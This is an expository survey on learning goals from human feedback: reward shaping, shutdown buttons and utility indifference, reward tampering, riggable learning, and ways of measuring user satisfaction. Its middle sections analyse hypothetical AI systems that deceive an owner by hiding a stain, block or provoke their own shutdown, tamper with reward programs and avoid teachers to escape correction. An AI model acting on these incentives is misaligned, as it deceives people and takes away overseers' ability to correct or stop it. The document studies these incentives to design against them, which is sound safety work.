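*Active Reinforcement Learning* (2020) defines a learning problem with a fixed penalty each time the learner looks at a reward. The learner maximizes total reward, including rewards it doesn't look at, minus the total penalty. *Active Reinforcement Learning with Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (2018) uses two small worlds to show when looking is worthwhile. In "Late Fork", the learner has no choice until it reaches a fork, so it should look only at rewards that give information about the fork. In "Early Fork", the choice comes at the start and every later reward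 is relevant to it, so the learner should look at them all. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Active Queries* (2024) applies selective questioning to human feedback, where the cost of labels is a practical concern.

Assistance games, such as cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, can automatically account for the output a person gives up to teach a robot, because losing that output lowers the reward they share.

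A designer who penalizes the robot for corrections must also penalize it for mistakes that nobody corrects. If the designer penalizes only corrections, the robot gains by making its mistakes where the owner won't look. If an uncorrected mistake carries a penalty of 1 and a correction carries a penalty of 0.1, both the robot and the owner are better off when the owner corrects it.

### Beliefs and orders

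The owner may also care about her own state of mind, so Cederborg and Oudeyer let utility depend on both the world and her picture of it. As a result, even she can't observe how well the learner has done by her own standard, because part of that standard concerns facts she can't see.

Suppose a clean flat is worth 6 to the owner and believing it is clean is worth another 4. A robot that cleans the flat and shows her the result scores 10, and one that hides the dust scores 4. If there is a stain the robot can't remove, covering it scores 4 and admitting the failure scores 0. The robot therefore has a reason to deceive her, even though it gains nothing from the button.

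This may be right for an owner who only wants a calm evening before her guests arrive. If she wants fulfilment as well as felt satisfaction, the designer can count her belief that the flat is clean only when it is true. Covering the stain then adds no utility, while a robot that has cleaned the flat still gains 4 by letting her know.

Wanting to be obeyed is similar. An owner may want the robot to follow her orders because it is her flat, even when its own plan would turn out slightly better. If obedience in itself is worth 3 units of utility to her, the robot should give up a plan that is better by 2 but not one that is better by 5.

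The owner wants the robot to do as she says and to leave her free to decide what to say. This preference is hard to write down, because a simple bonus or penalty covers only the first part. If the robot gets 3 points of utility for every order it obeys, it gains by provoking easy orders, for instance by standing in a doorway until somebody tells it to move. If it loses 3 points for every order it disobeys, it can avoid the loss by staying out of earshot when an unwelcome order is likely.

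### Adding praise to a reward

Designers often have some other measure of success and use human feedback only to speed up learning. Zhang, Torabi and colleagues (2021), in *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, note that such guidance can greatly shorten training even when a reward is already available. The simplest way to use praise is to add it to that reward, but an arbitrary addition can change which policy is best (*Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice*, 2020).

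Andrew Ng and colleagues proved in 1999 that one kind of addition is safe. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its *potential*, and adds this reward for moving from s to s′:

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

With a discount factor γ of 1, the addition is just the change in potential, like the height gained on a hill walk. A walker who returns to the starting point has gained no height overall, and the additions round a loop from A to B to C and back cancel in the same way:

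[Φ(B) − Φ(A)] + [Φ(C) − Φ(B)] + [Φ(A) − Φ(C)] = 0

When γ is below 1, the additions round a loop need not sum to zero, and *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that every one of them can be positive. With γ = 0.9, Φ(A) = −10 and Φ(B) = −9.5, moving from A to B adds 1.45 and moving back adds 0.5, so the discounted total for the round trip is 1.45 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 1.9. Standing still at A adds 1 per step, so two steps there give the same total, 1 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.9.

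Over n steps, the discounted additions always come to

γⁿΦ(last state) − Φ(first state)

If the task goes on forever and the potentials are bounded, the first term shrinks to nothing. Every policy that starts at A then collects the same extra 10, so the learner can't gain by looping. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) draws the stronger conclusion that the ranking of all policies stays the same, and not only the choice of the best one. (If the task can end, the first term doesn't vanish, and the designer has to give every final state a potential of zero.)

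Human praise doesn't have this form. The teacher in the earlier example gives +1 for a step towards the goal and −0.5 for a step away. With γ = 1, the first signal requires the nearer square's potential to be higher by 1, and the second requires a difference of 0.5. No potential satisfies both, and the learner gains 0.5 each time it goes round the loop. People's feedback also depends on how the learner behaved before, while a potential depends only on the state. A designer who wants the guarantee could use people's feedback to estimate how promising each state is, treat the estimates as potentials, and reward the learner with the differences.

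Language models that write reward functions can create the same problem. According to *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026), the rewards generated in its experiments don't follow the formula and carry no guarantee. A one-time bonus for reaching a milestone can't accumulate, but it can still change which route the learner prefers. A bonus at every step is worse, because finishing late can then earn the learner more reward than finishing early.

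### An espresso machine with two objectives

Shaping assumes that the praise and the other reward serve the same task. They conflict in Van Moffaert, De Hauwere and colleagues' *Learning from Conflicting MDP and Human Reinforcements*, where an office espresso machine has to decide when to switch itself on. Energy use, which is easy to measure, is lowest when the machine is always off, but the people who want coffee would be happiest if it were always on.

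The researchers expected people to take good service for granted, so they counted only complaints. Each complaint was an override, in which somebody found the machine off, switched it on by hand and waited for the water to heat. The learner treated energy use and overrides as separate objectives, and the researchers tried two sets of weights. Leaving the machine on all day cost €579 a year and led to no overrides. A schedule that favoured the users ran it for 8 hours a day, cost €193 and averaged 1.2 overrides. One that favoured saving energy ran it for 2 hours and 50 minutes, cost €68 and averaged 2.1 overrides. The last figure surprised the researchers, but even this schedule covered the busiest times.

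A designer who sees only one combined score could easily miss that €125 of the savings came with 0.9 more overrides. Keeping the objectives separate leaves the decision to people who can judge whether the savings are worth the extra overrides.

An override is a signal to the machine, and it also means that somebody has to wait for coffee. The test shows which of these should count. If the machine disabled its own switch, overrides would fall to zero, but the office would have no coffee at those times. The waiting should therefore be in the utility function, and overrides are a way to estimate it. The estimate is incomplete because a person who finds the machine cold and goes to a café leaves no record.

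### A button that changes the goal

An off switch is harder to classify. A machine could treat a press as evidence that it is doing harm, and decide for itself whether to stop. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) discusses a 2017 result, the "off-switch game", in which a machine that tries to maximize a person's utility but is unsure what that person wants will accept being switched off. But this works only if the machine already has the right aim.

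*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) illustrates the danger with a machine that pursues the inner satisfaction of all humans. Its programmers expect to correct it by telling it when they are dissatisfied. The machine would use what it learns to find out whether opiates or stimulants satisfy people more, and it would still resist being turned off, because a shutdown would end the satisfaction.

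The programmers could instead let the press itself decide what the machine should do:

U = U_N if nobody presses the button

U = U_S if somebody presses it

U_N scores the machine's normal work, and U_S rewards shutting down. Soares and colleagues want the combined function to meet five conditions. The machine should shut down when someone presses the shutdown button, and it should have no incentive to prevent a press and none to cause one. Any new machines it builds should obey the button too. The machine should otherwise do its normal work as well as it can.

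The machine's choice depends critically on the value it assigns to a shutdown. Suppose normal work is worth 10 and there is a 50% chance that the shutdown button will be pressed. The machine can try to block the button, which lowers that chance to 10%, or alarm its programmers, which raises it to 90%. Either effort reduces the value of its work to 9.

| Value of shutting down after a press | Just work | Block the button | Provoke a press |
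|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 8.3 | 2.7 |
| 10 | 10 | 9.1 | 9.9 |
| 18 | 14 | 9.9 | 17.1 |

If a shutdown is worth 2 to the machine, it blocks the button. If a shutdown is worth 18, it provokes a press, perhaps by doing something harmful on purpose. It just does its work only when the value is in between. The right value also depends on how much that work is worth. If the machine wins a lottery and its work becomes worth 50, a shutdown worth 10 becomes a loss to avoid.

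Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, had considered an AI watched by a person with a finger on a detonator. Such an AI has a reason to seize the detonator, unless it is somehow indifferent to the explosion. Soares and colleagues adapt this idea by adding a correction to U_S after each first action a:

f(a) = (expected U_N if nobody presses, given a) − (expected U_S if somebody presses, given a)

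If work is worth 10 and shutting down is worth 2, the correction is 8, and the total is 10 with or without a press. After the lottery win, the correction is 48 and the total is 50 either way. The machine still shuts down after a press, because the correction is the same whatever it does next. It also won't give up any of its normal work just to change the chance of a press.

### Where indifference fails

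The corrected machine behaves as though nobody will ever press the button, which has odd results. In an example from Soares and colleagues, a machine gets 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails, so watching the coin is worth 5 on average. The machine could instead build a small arm that presses its own shutdown button whenever the coin lands tails. No press then means the coin landed heads, so the expected value of normal work *given no press* is 10. The correction makes the pressed case worth 10 as well. The machine therefore builds the arm, even though the arm doesn't affect the coin.

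A real machine might similarly arrange to be shut down after any disappointing outcome, or try to stop its programmers from shutting it down after a good one. It would pass the simple test at the start of this section, because it gains nothing from a press that changes nothing else. But it does gain from a link between presses and bad news, so a designer has to check for such links too.

Indifference also gives the machine no reason to pass the button on. Suppose it writes software for heavy building machinery, and leaving out the emergency stop saves work worth 0.01. If someone then presses the button and the machinery keeps moving, U_S falls by 1,000. But the correction rises by 1,000.01 to keep the two cases equal, so the machine expects to be 0.01 better off and leaves out the stop. Soares and colleagues think a different way of reasoning about "what if" questions might solve the coin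 problem, but that this one is harder because indifference depends on the correction. They add that nobody has a good definition of a safe shutdown for a machine halfway through constructing a building.

Later work has moved in several directions. *Corrigibility Transformation* offers a way to convert any goal into one that accepts changes. It meets four of the five conditions directly and needs an extension for the one about new machines. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) treats shutdown as a special case of an assistance game, in which the robot can block its own shutdown or cause it. There the command works as an emergency stop whose utility doesn't depend on the task. ("Non-Archimedean" utilities allow one consideration to outweigh any amount of another.)

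Some authors question the ban on causing a shutdown. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) drops it because a machine whose actions would lead to catastrophe may be right to encourage people to switch it off. *Shutdown-seeking AI* (2024) goes further and proposes machines whose goal is to be shut down. If such a machine escaped human control and could reach its own off-button, it would press it. The paper accepts that the machine may manipulate people into shutting it down, but argues that this is not so serious. That seems to underestimate the problem if the easiest way to get people to press the button is to frighten them.

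### Tampering with the reward

A learner may also be able to change the process that turns a teacher's signals into its goal. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) call this *reward tampering* in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, and use a small grid world to compare ways of preventing it. The user wants diamonds, not rocks, in a goal area, but the program that calculates the reward initially rewards rocks instead by mistake. The user corrects the program if the learner passes by. Two other squares change the program's rewards for rocks and diamonds when the learner steps on them.

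An ordinary reinforcement learner that has worked all this out changes the program so that rocks and diamonds both give a reward of +1, then collects both. It does this because it is maximizing the reward it will receive.

One remedy is to have the learner judge its plans by its current reward program, so that it gains nothing from a more generous program later. But if it foresees that a correction would change its future behaviour, it has a reason to avoid the user, and it keeps collecting rocks. If it instead plans as though its current goal will never change, it doesn't avoid the user or touch the two squares, so it passes the user, receives the correction and collects diamonds.

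Another remedy is to treat the correction as evidence about the reward that the user intended. This learner heads for the user straight away, because it wants to know what to collect. Everitt and colleagues show that it has no reason to influence the user's signals except to make them more informative, as long as three conditions hold:

- The learner's reward doesn't depend on the signals themselves.
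- The signals don't directly change the rest of the world.
- The signals carry no information about how the world works, apart from what the user wants.

The first condition is close to a formal version of the test for counting a signal. A penalty for using the teacher's time violates this condition, but only mildly, because it gives the learner a reason to ask fewer questions and no reason to prefer one answer to another. There is also a good reason to include the penalty, since Everitt and colleagues warn that a learner whose only goal is more information might interrogate the user by force.

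Even if the utility function leaves out the teacher's signals, the learner can still corrupt its other sources of information. In another version of the grid, the learner can tape pictures of diamonds over its camera, and a program that rewards it for visible diamonds will count the pictures. Everitt and colleagues suggest basing the reward on what the learner believes about the actual diamonds. This works only if the reward program can read those beliefs correctly.

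*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) considers machines that can shut down and can also rewire their reward to a constant more than twice as large as anything they could normally receive. It proves that no single reward whose discounted sum the machine maximizes can meet all five of Soares and colleagues' conditions in every world where the machine has these options. The proof does not rule out designs that keep safety and task performance as separate quantities, as the espresso machine did with energy and overrides.

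### Choosing which parent to ask

A learner can also steer what it learns by choosing whom to ask, without altering any program. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) describes a child who asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and adopts the answer as a goal. Success as a banker is worth 10 and success as a doctor is worth 1, because it is easier to do well in banking.

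Suppose the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor". The child can then choose a goal by choosing which parent to ask, and Armstrong and colleagues call such a process *riggable*. A learner that maximizes the reward it expects to end up with asks the mother. It would do so even if asking her were certain to lower its reward by 1 under both goals, because being judged by the easier goal would still give it 10 − 1, which is more than 1.

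A process is *unriggable* if the learner's actions can't change the goal it will end up with on average. This is true if each parent is equally likely to give either answer, independently of the other, because the chance of "banker" is 50% whichever parent the child asks. But when the parents disagree, the child's choice of whom to ask still decides the career. If the parents always agree, asking either of them only reveals a fact that was already settled. Armstrong and colleagues call this kind of process *uninfluenceable*, and every uninfluenceable process is also unriggable.

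Unriggable learning can still go badly wrong. In another of their examples, a coin toss decides whether a program plays white or black at chess, and the program's goal is supposed to be for its own side to win. Before the toss, the program can swap the two goals, so that its goal will be for the other side to win. Each goal still has a 50% chance, so the process is unriggable. But losing on purpose is much easier than winning, so the program makes the swap.

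Their remedy is to tie the goal to something the learner can't affect. If a machine is told to follow the instructions that someone *will* put in an envelope in an hour, it can write them itself. It gains nothing by doing that if it is told instead to follow the instructions that someone *would have* put there if nobody had switched the machine on.

Armstrong and colleagues tested this in a grid with money, a stethoscope and two parents. Each step carried a penalty of 0.1. The "counterfactual" learner's goal was whatever the mother would say if asked, which the researchers treated as correct.

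| Parents' answers | What the ordinary learner does | Its own estimate of its score | Its score by the correct goal | Counterfactual learner's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother always says "banker", father "doctor" | Asks the mother, though it knows her answer | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both always say "doctor" | Asks nobody and takes the money | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Each answer is a separate coin toss | Asks the father, who is nearer | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |

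The middle row is the most worrying for anyone who wants machines to learn from people. The ordinary learner can predict that either parent would say "doctor", but its goal changes only when it hears the answer, so it avoids the conversation. A machine that could predict a correction might avoid its teacher for the same reason.

Designers of a counterfactual learner must decide in advance whose hypothetical answer counts and what "asking" means, and the learner may ignore a real correction that the teacher wouldn't have made in the imagined situation. Armstrong and colleagues accept that if people can modify a learning process while it runs, it will almost certainly be riggable. Everitt and colleagues propose a compromise in which the machine learns its goal in an uninfluenceable way but plans as though nobody will ever change how it learns. The machine would then have no reason to stop its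 users from replacing its learning method if that method began to go wrong.

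## How human satisfaction can be measured

A designer can't observe people's satisfaction directly. The machine receives a rating, a click, a length of time, an expression or a sentence, and the designer needs a rule for turning it into a number.

Researchers can check a satisfaction score by measuring again to see if the result is similar, or by comparing it with another measure, preferably the person's own report. Many published checks are weaker because they compare two observers' guesses about a user's satisfaction.

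### Ratings and comparisons

The direct method is to ask users, who either score answers from 1 to 5 or pick the better of two answers. The designer then averages the scores or counts the wins. Comparisons only rank the versions, so if version B wins 60% of its comparisons with version A, users may love both or be fed up with both. Ratings do indicate a level of satisfaction, but a 4 may be faint praise from one user and the highest score another ever gives.

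Percentage changes in satisfaction ratings can mislead because they depend on where the scale starts. *GTALIGN* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that its training method raised users' satisfaction on a 1–5 scale by 11.3%. For example, a rise from 3.5 to 3.9 on that scale is 11.4%, but if the same five answers were numbered 0 to 4, the rise would be from 2.5 to 2.9, or 16%.

For training, Zhu and colleagues replaced the user's judgment with a formula. It calculates the user's "welfare" by giving answer quality a weight of 0.5, a score that penalizes long chains of reasoning 0.3, and a score that penalizes long answers 0.2. A formula like this is easy to apply, but the weights are the designer's guess until someone compares the results with what users report.

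Companies also pay outsiders to judge on users' behalf. In *Persona-Guided LLM Agents for Task-Oriented Dialogue* (2026), two annotators read 175 pairs of dialogues and, for each pair, either chose the system the user would find more satisfying or called it a tie ("About the same"). They agreed 47.4% of the time, compared with about 35% expected by chance. Excluding ties, they agreed 65.1% of the time. Two language models applying the same criteria agreed with the annotators more often than the annotators agreed with each other, 59.0% of the time with ties and 76.3% without.

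That doesn't make the models better judges than people, because they may only have been less erratic. Suppose a model always gives the typical opinion, and each annotator independently departs from it 24% of the time. The model then agrees with each annotator 76% of the time, while two annotators agree only 0.76² + 0.24² = 64% of the time, which is close to what the study found. The check also compares observers only with each other, so it doesn't show whether the users would have agreed with any of them.

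### Who clicks the thumbs

Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings are usually summarized as the share that are positive, but few people give them. *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) followed 372 Google developers who used a coding assistant for nine weeks. They rated about 200 of 36,000 turns, or 0.6%.

*Who's in Charge?* (2026) reports that 75.7% of user ratings of Anthropic's Claude were positive in October 2024 and 73.4% in November, based on a sample of 42,857 rated interactions from each month. It warns that these users chose whether to give a rating and that the rates don't describe Claude's general traffic.

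An invented example shows how much this can matter. Version A of an assistant satisfies 70% of its users and version B satisfies 60%. Dissatisfied users click thumbs-down at a rate of 3% on both. Satisfied users click thumbs-up at a rate of 1% on A and 2% on B. With 10,000 users each:

| | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfied users | 7,000 | 6,000 |
| Thumbs up | 70 | 120 |
| Dissatisfied users | 3,000 | 4,000 |
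| Thumbs down | 90 | 120 |
| Thumbs-up share | 44% | 50% |

The worse version wins. With a million users each, the shares would still be 44% and 50%, and the designer would only feel surer of them. In general,

thumbs up ÷ thumbs down = (satisfied ÷ dissatisfied) × (click rate of the satisfied ÷ click rate of the dissatisfied)

If satisfied users had clicked at a rate of 1% on both versions, the shares would have been 44% and 33%, which are far too low but in the right order. B's satisfied users would need to click only about 1.6 times as often as A's to reverse that order. This could happen if B asks for a rating after each success, or if A's satisfied users have stopped giving ratings, as Cobot's seem to have done.

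According to *From customer survey feedback to software improvements* (2025), satisfied and dissatisfied users both click a feedback button more often than neutral ones. Asking for feedback brings in some people who would have stayed silent but annoys others, so it replaces one bias with another. In two surveys of software users described in *Integrating Multi-Label Classification and Generative AI for Scalable Analysis of User Feedback* (2026), positive written comments went with high satisfaction, but negative ones were a poor sign of low satisfaction. People who like a product still report faults because they hope somebody will fix them.

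The same paper reweights answers to reduce the bias. If occasional users make up 60% of all users but only 30% of those who respond, each of their answers counts double. This helps when the people who respond are typical of their group. In the thumbs example, satisfaction itself affects who clicks, so weighting by age, country or frequency of use would not remove the bias.

People are more likely to abandon longer questionnaires. In the survey of chat-assistant users in *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), 81.4% of those who finished used an assistant daily, compared with 28.7% of those who gave up partway. Finishers rated ChatGPT 3.83 on average, while the 20 people who rated it but did not finish gave it 3.50. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.301), but with so few ratings from people who gave up, the survey could easily have missed a real difference.

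The better remedy is to choose users at random and get most of them to answer. If 80% answer and 70% of those are satisfied, the true figure for all users is between 56% and 76%, whatever the other 20% think. If only 2% answer and 70% of those are satisfied, the true figure could be anywhere from 1.4% to 99.4%.

### When more use means less benefit

*Engagement* is how much people use a system. Designers can measure it for every user from logs of how long each session lasted, how many messages the user sent and whether the user came back. To treat engagement as a measure of satisfaction, they have to assume that people's choices show what they want, which economists call *revealed preference*.

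*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares such a designer to a party host who refills a bowl of potato chips after a guest has nearly emptied it. The guest may have been hoping somebody would take the bowl away. If the bowl had held salad, refilling it would probably have been right.

In their model, a user goes through a stream of items such as posts or videos. An impulsive part of the user, "system 1", reacts first. If it likes the item, the user moves on to the next one without thinking. Otherwise the reflective part, "system 2", decides whether to stay. Four numbers describe the situation:

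- v is the average value of an item to system 2 while it is still interested.
- W is what system 2 gives up by spending the time here and not elsewhere.
- q is the chance, after each item, that system 2 still wants more.
- p is the chance that an item hooks system 1, which Kleinberg and colleagues call *moreishness*.

For the first 1/(1 − q) items on average, system 2 is interested and gains v − W from each. Then it has had enough, but the user can't leave until an item fails to hook system 1. This takes another p/(1 − p) items on average, and each of them costs W. So, for a user who visits at all,

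average session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

average benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

If the benefit would be negative, system 2 decides not to visit. With v = 3, W = 1 and q = 0.8, the results are:

| Moreishness (p) | Items per session | Benefit to the user |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 9 |
| 0.8 | 9 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 14 | 1 |
| 0.92 | 0 | 0 (the user stays away) |

A designer who tracks only session length sees steady progress until users suddenly quit "cold turkey". Sessions are longest, at 15 items, when the benefit reaches zero. But sessions can also lengthen because the content is more interesting. If this raises q to 0.9 while p stays at 0, the average session has 10 items and the benefit is 20. In the log, this looks almost the same as the nine-item session, which had a benefit of only 6.

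Content can also hold people because it takes too long to give them what they came for. A drawn-out series of instructional videos might have q = 0.95 and v = 1.3. With p = 0, people watch 20 videos and gain 6 in total, whereas five better ones would give them 10. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that whenever the most engaging content is not the most beneficial, it is either more moreish or holds people's interest longer while giving less value per item. They also prove that maximizing engagement works almost as well as maximizing benefit when nothing is very moreish and all items have about the same value.

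The designer can't tell from session lengths alone which case applies, but a small survey can help. If satisfaction rises with session length and then falls, the content is probably valuable but hard to stop consuming. Users can also say how long they meant to stay. At p = 0.8 they wanted 5 items and consumed 9. This gap between intended and actual use indicates moreishness, but a designer shouldn't simply minimize it, because someone who never visits also has no gap.

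The model is theoretical, and treating system 2's wishes as what the user really wants is a value judgment. The model also assumes that system 2 correctly predicts how much a visit will be worth. If those predictions are right, return visits are a better sign of benefit than long sessions, but someone who opens an app out of habit isn't making such a prediction.

Nam and colleagues found that chats with a negative tone lasted about 10 turns, compared with about 6 for positive chats and about 4 for neutral ones. Many of the long chats may have gone on because the assistant kept getting things wrong.

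### Learning what a face means

Hibbard wanted machines to recognise happiness in people's faces. In a small experiment, Veeriah, Pilarski and Sutton (*Face valuing*, 2016) let a learner work out for itself what one person's expressions meant. A simulated hand had to choose the grip the user had in mind for an object and then move forward to grasp it. The user could press a button that gave a reward of −5 and sent the hand back to the start.

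A webcam tracked 23 points on the user's eyebrows and mouth. The learner used their positions to estimate the total future reward. For example, if a certain frown usually preceded two button presses, the estimate for that frown would settle near −10. The learner had no other input, not even the object or the grip. It learned to keep switching grips until the user's expression signaled "go ahead".

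In the hardest test, each of the 15 rounds used a new object. The face-reading learner needed an average of 137.4 button presses over five runs, compared with 623.6 for a learner that was given the grip and the object but not the face. With only two grips to choose from, the learner without face data did better.

The difference is large, but the test favoured the learner with the camera. The other learner identified objects by label, so nothing it had learned about one object helped with the next. All the data came from a single well-trained user who was told to be as expressive as possible, whereas people at their desks often show very little expression. The number the learner attaches to a face also predicts button presses rather than measuring pleasure. If a user smiled sarcastically before every press, the learner would come to treat smiles as bad.

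There is some evidence that smiles carry information about well-being more generally. Kaiser and Oswald (2022), in *The scientific value of numerical measures of human feelings*, cite a finding that the intensity of people's smiles correlates with their well-being scores about two years later. But we can infer little from this correlation about what one smile at one answer means.

### Asking a language model to read the conversation

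Users of chat assistants mostly type, so a designer can ask a language model to judge from the text whether they are satisfied. *LLM-guided Plan and Retrieval* (2025) includes a prompt that instructs the model to read a conversation and reply only "satisfied", "dissatisfied" or "neutral".

Nam and colleagues used five labels for the tone of each message after the first, scored from −1 (extremely negative) to 1 (extremely positive) in steps of 0.5. A conversation's score is the average of its message scores. The model misclassified pasted error messages as anger, so the researchers had it remove them before judging the rest. Averaging loses information, since one annoyed message and one grateful one have the same average as two neutral messages.

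This method found a positive or negative tone in about 8% of turns, more than 13 times the number with a thumbs click. To check it, two of the researchers read 50 messages from each category in context and labelled the tone themselves. The model's label matched theirs 75% of the time. Only 32 messages had both a clear tone and a thumbs click, and the two were significantly associated.

The model can usually detect annoyance in the wording of a message, but users don't always express it. *Beyond Fluent Responses* (Saito, Numaya and colleagues, 2026) used 107 conversations in which ChatGPT users had marked the replies that dissatisfied them. The task was to identify the user messages that came straight after such a reply, which made up 17.8% of the 824 user messages.

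The researchers scored each method by its *average precision*. Each method ranks the messages by how likely they are to follow a dissatisfying reply, and those above a cutoff are flagged. The score is roughly the share of flagged messages that really did follow such a reply, averaged over different cutoffs. Random ranking scores 17.8%. GPT-5.1 scored 26% when given only the user's message, and about 20% when also given the assistant's reply, apparently because it misclassified ordinary changes of topic as dissatisfaction. A small model trained on the data scored 33%.

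Some methods did better when they could compare a message with the user's previous one. For example, one user asked for an Instagram profile text for a watch shop, then wrote only "SHORTER", which isn't hostile but is a sudden change from a full request. The data set is small, and a larger one might allow better detectors, but the gap between 75% agreement on tone and these scores suggests that much dissatisfaction barely shows in the text.

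Finer judgements of satisfaction are even harder. *Personalized Turn-Level User Conversation Satisfaction Benchmark* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compared scores from language models with the 1–5 ratings that 90 people gave to 6,474 replies while planning recipes, gifts, trips and what to learn. When the models had no information about the user, their scores correlated with the ratings at only 0.13 to 0.21, where 0 means no correlation and 1 means a perfect one.

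A judge that also had a summary of how the same user had rated earlier conversations reached a correlation of 0.36, but a method that only reused the user's ratings of similar earlier replies reached 0.33. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from knowing how generously someone rates, and little from understanding what pleased them about this answer. A stronger model raised the correlation to 0.42 in a test with 20 of the users.

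Wang and colleagues also adjusted the judge's scores to match each user's rating habits. The judge ranks a batch of replies, and the adjustment gives the batch the same spread of scores as the user's past ratings. This corrects for generous and harsh raters, but it would hide an improvement if every reply in the batch had pleased the user more than usual. The researchers recommend using their judge to screen models before a study with real users, not to replace that study.

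### Surveys of mood and life satisfaction

Well-being surveys measure people's satisfaction with life as a whole, which can be low even if they are pleased with every answer an assistant gives. In a large German household survey, which *Regional COVID-19 measures and effects on subjective well-being in Germany* draws on, respondents answer the question "All in all, how satisfied are you with your life at the moment?" on a scale from 0 to 10.

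In the same survey, people rate how often they have felt angry, worried, happy and sad in the last four weeks, from 1 for very rarely to 5 for very often. Researchers reverse the scores for the three unpleasant feelings and average all four to get a mood score. Someone who answers 2, 3, 4 and 1 gets 4, 3, 4 and 5 after the reversal, so their mood score is 4.

On the Satisfaction With Life Scale, people rate their agreement with five statements, such as "In most ways my life is close to my ideal", from 1 to 7. Using several statements reduces the effect of chance variation in any one answer. *Dimensions of Subjective Well-Being* reports that when people retook the survey about four weeks later, their two scores correlated at about 0.80 on this scale and about 0.67 on single questions.

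Mood scores are less stable. Scores on the German mood scale correlated at 0.54 with scores four to seven weeks later. In *Test–retest reliability of reinforcement learning parameters*, correlations over five weeks ranged from 0.37 for hunger to 0.77 for feeling relaxed. Moods and appetites do change in a month, so low correlations needn't mean that the questions are bad. Life satisfaction shouldn't change much that quickly, so more of its instability is probably measurement error.

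Such errors make other checks look worse than they should. If two questions measure exactly the same thing but each has a reliability of 0.67, their answers will correlate at only about 0.67.

People might answer consistently without reporting anything important, so Kaiser and Oswald tested whether the answers predict what people do. They used surveys that followed people in Britain, Germany and Australia over many years, with a sample of about 700,000. For each country, they compared two ways of predicting whether someone would change jobs, move house, separate from a partner or go to hospital in the following year. One used a single number, the person's satisfaction with that part of life, and the other used a set of facts such as income, education, marital status and number of children.

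The single number predicted better in 9 of the 12 comparisons. The margins were mostly small, but it is striking that an invented number could predict about as well as so many facts. The chance of leaving also fell in a nearly straight line as satisfaction rose, which suggests that people space their answers fairly evenly. This doesn't prove that they do, because the chance of leaving may not fall in a straight line as people's feelings improve.

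### Whether the answers can be averaged

To average survey answers, researchers have to decide how far apart the answers are. Suppose a question about happiness has three possible answers. Everyone in the first group gives the middle one, while the second group splits evenly between the lowest and the highest. If the answers count as 1, 2 and 3, both groups average 2. If they count as 1, 2 and 5, the second group looks happier, with an average of 3 against 2. If they count as 1, 4 and 5, the first group looks happier, with an average of 4 against 3. All three codings keep the answers in the right order, and the data give no reason to prefer one over another.

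Bond and Lang (2019), in *The sad truth about happiness scales*, argue that this problem affects happiness research as a whole. They argue that ranking two groups by average happiness without further assumptions requires conditions so strong that real data will probably never meet them.

A common way round the problem is to assume that happiness follows a bell curve in each group and to estimate the curves from the answers. But the units of the curve are as arbitrary as the labels. If the first group's curve has a mean of 1.0 and a variance of 0.5, and the second's has a mean of 0.9 and a variance of 1, the first group looks happier. Replacing every person's value h with e^h stretches the upper end of the scale and leaves everybody in the same order. The average of e^h is e^(mean + variance/2), which is 3.5 for the first group and 4.1 for the second, so the second group now looks happier.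 The ranking holds under every change of scale that preserves people's order only if the two variances are exactly equal.

A companion paper, *The Sad Truth About Happiness Scales: Empirical Results*, re-examined nine well-known findings, including those on marriage, children, disability and the trade-off between inflation and unemployment. None held without assumptions about how happiness is distributed. Bond told Purdue University (2019) that survey answers are broad categories, which can hide differences in intensity. *The Sad Truth About Happiness Scales* reports that the data consistently reject the assumption that different groups translate feelings into answers in the same way.

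Kaiser and Lepinteur (2025), in *Measuring the Unmeasurable?*, revised in June 2026, accept that results can be reversed in principle and ask how strange the coding would have to be. They look at the gaps between neighbouring answers and calculate

C = standard deviation of the gaps ÷ largest standard deviation possible

C is 0 when the gaps are equal and 1 when a single gap covers the whole scale. The codings 1-2-5 and 1-4-5 each put a quarter of the scale in one gap and three quarters in the other, so C is 0.5 for both.

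They then asked 1,127 people in the United States and Britain to rate their lives from 0 to 10 and to arrange sliders to show how far apart they had assumed the answers were. The sliders began in random positions so that nobody could produce even spacing by leaving them alone. Among people who passed the attention and comprehension checks, the average C was 0.17 after correcting for lack of effort, and other methods gave similar estimates. The random starting positions had an average C of about 0.3, so people's spacing was clearly closer to even than chance would produce, but not perfectly even.

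In the example, the two groups tie under even spacing, so the slightest unevenness separates them. If 55% of the second group give the highest answer and 45% the lowest, their average is 2.1 under even spacing, and any C above 0.1 puts the first group ahead. If the split is 60 to 40, C must be above 0.2, which is more than people's average C, though that average comes from an 11-point scale.

If one group has the larger share of its members above every line between neighbouring answers, no change in the spacing of the numbers assigned to those answers can give the other group a higher average. In the example, the first group has the larger share above the lower line, 100% to 50%, but the smaller share above the upper one, 0% to 50%, so which group has the higher average depends on the spacing.

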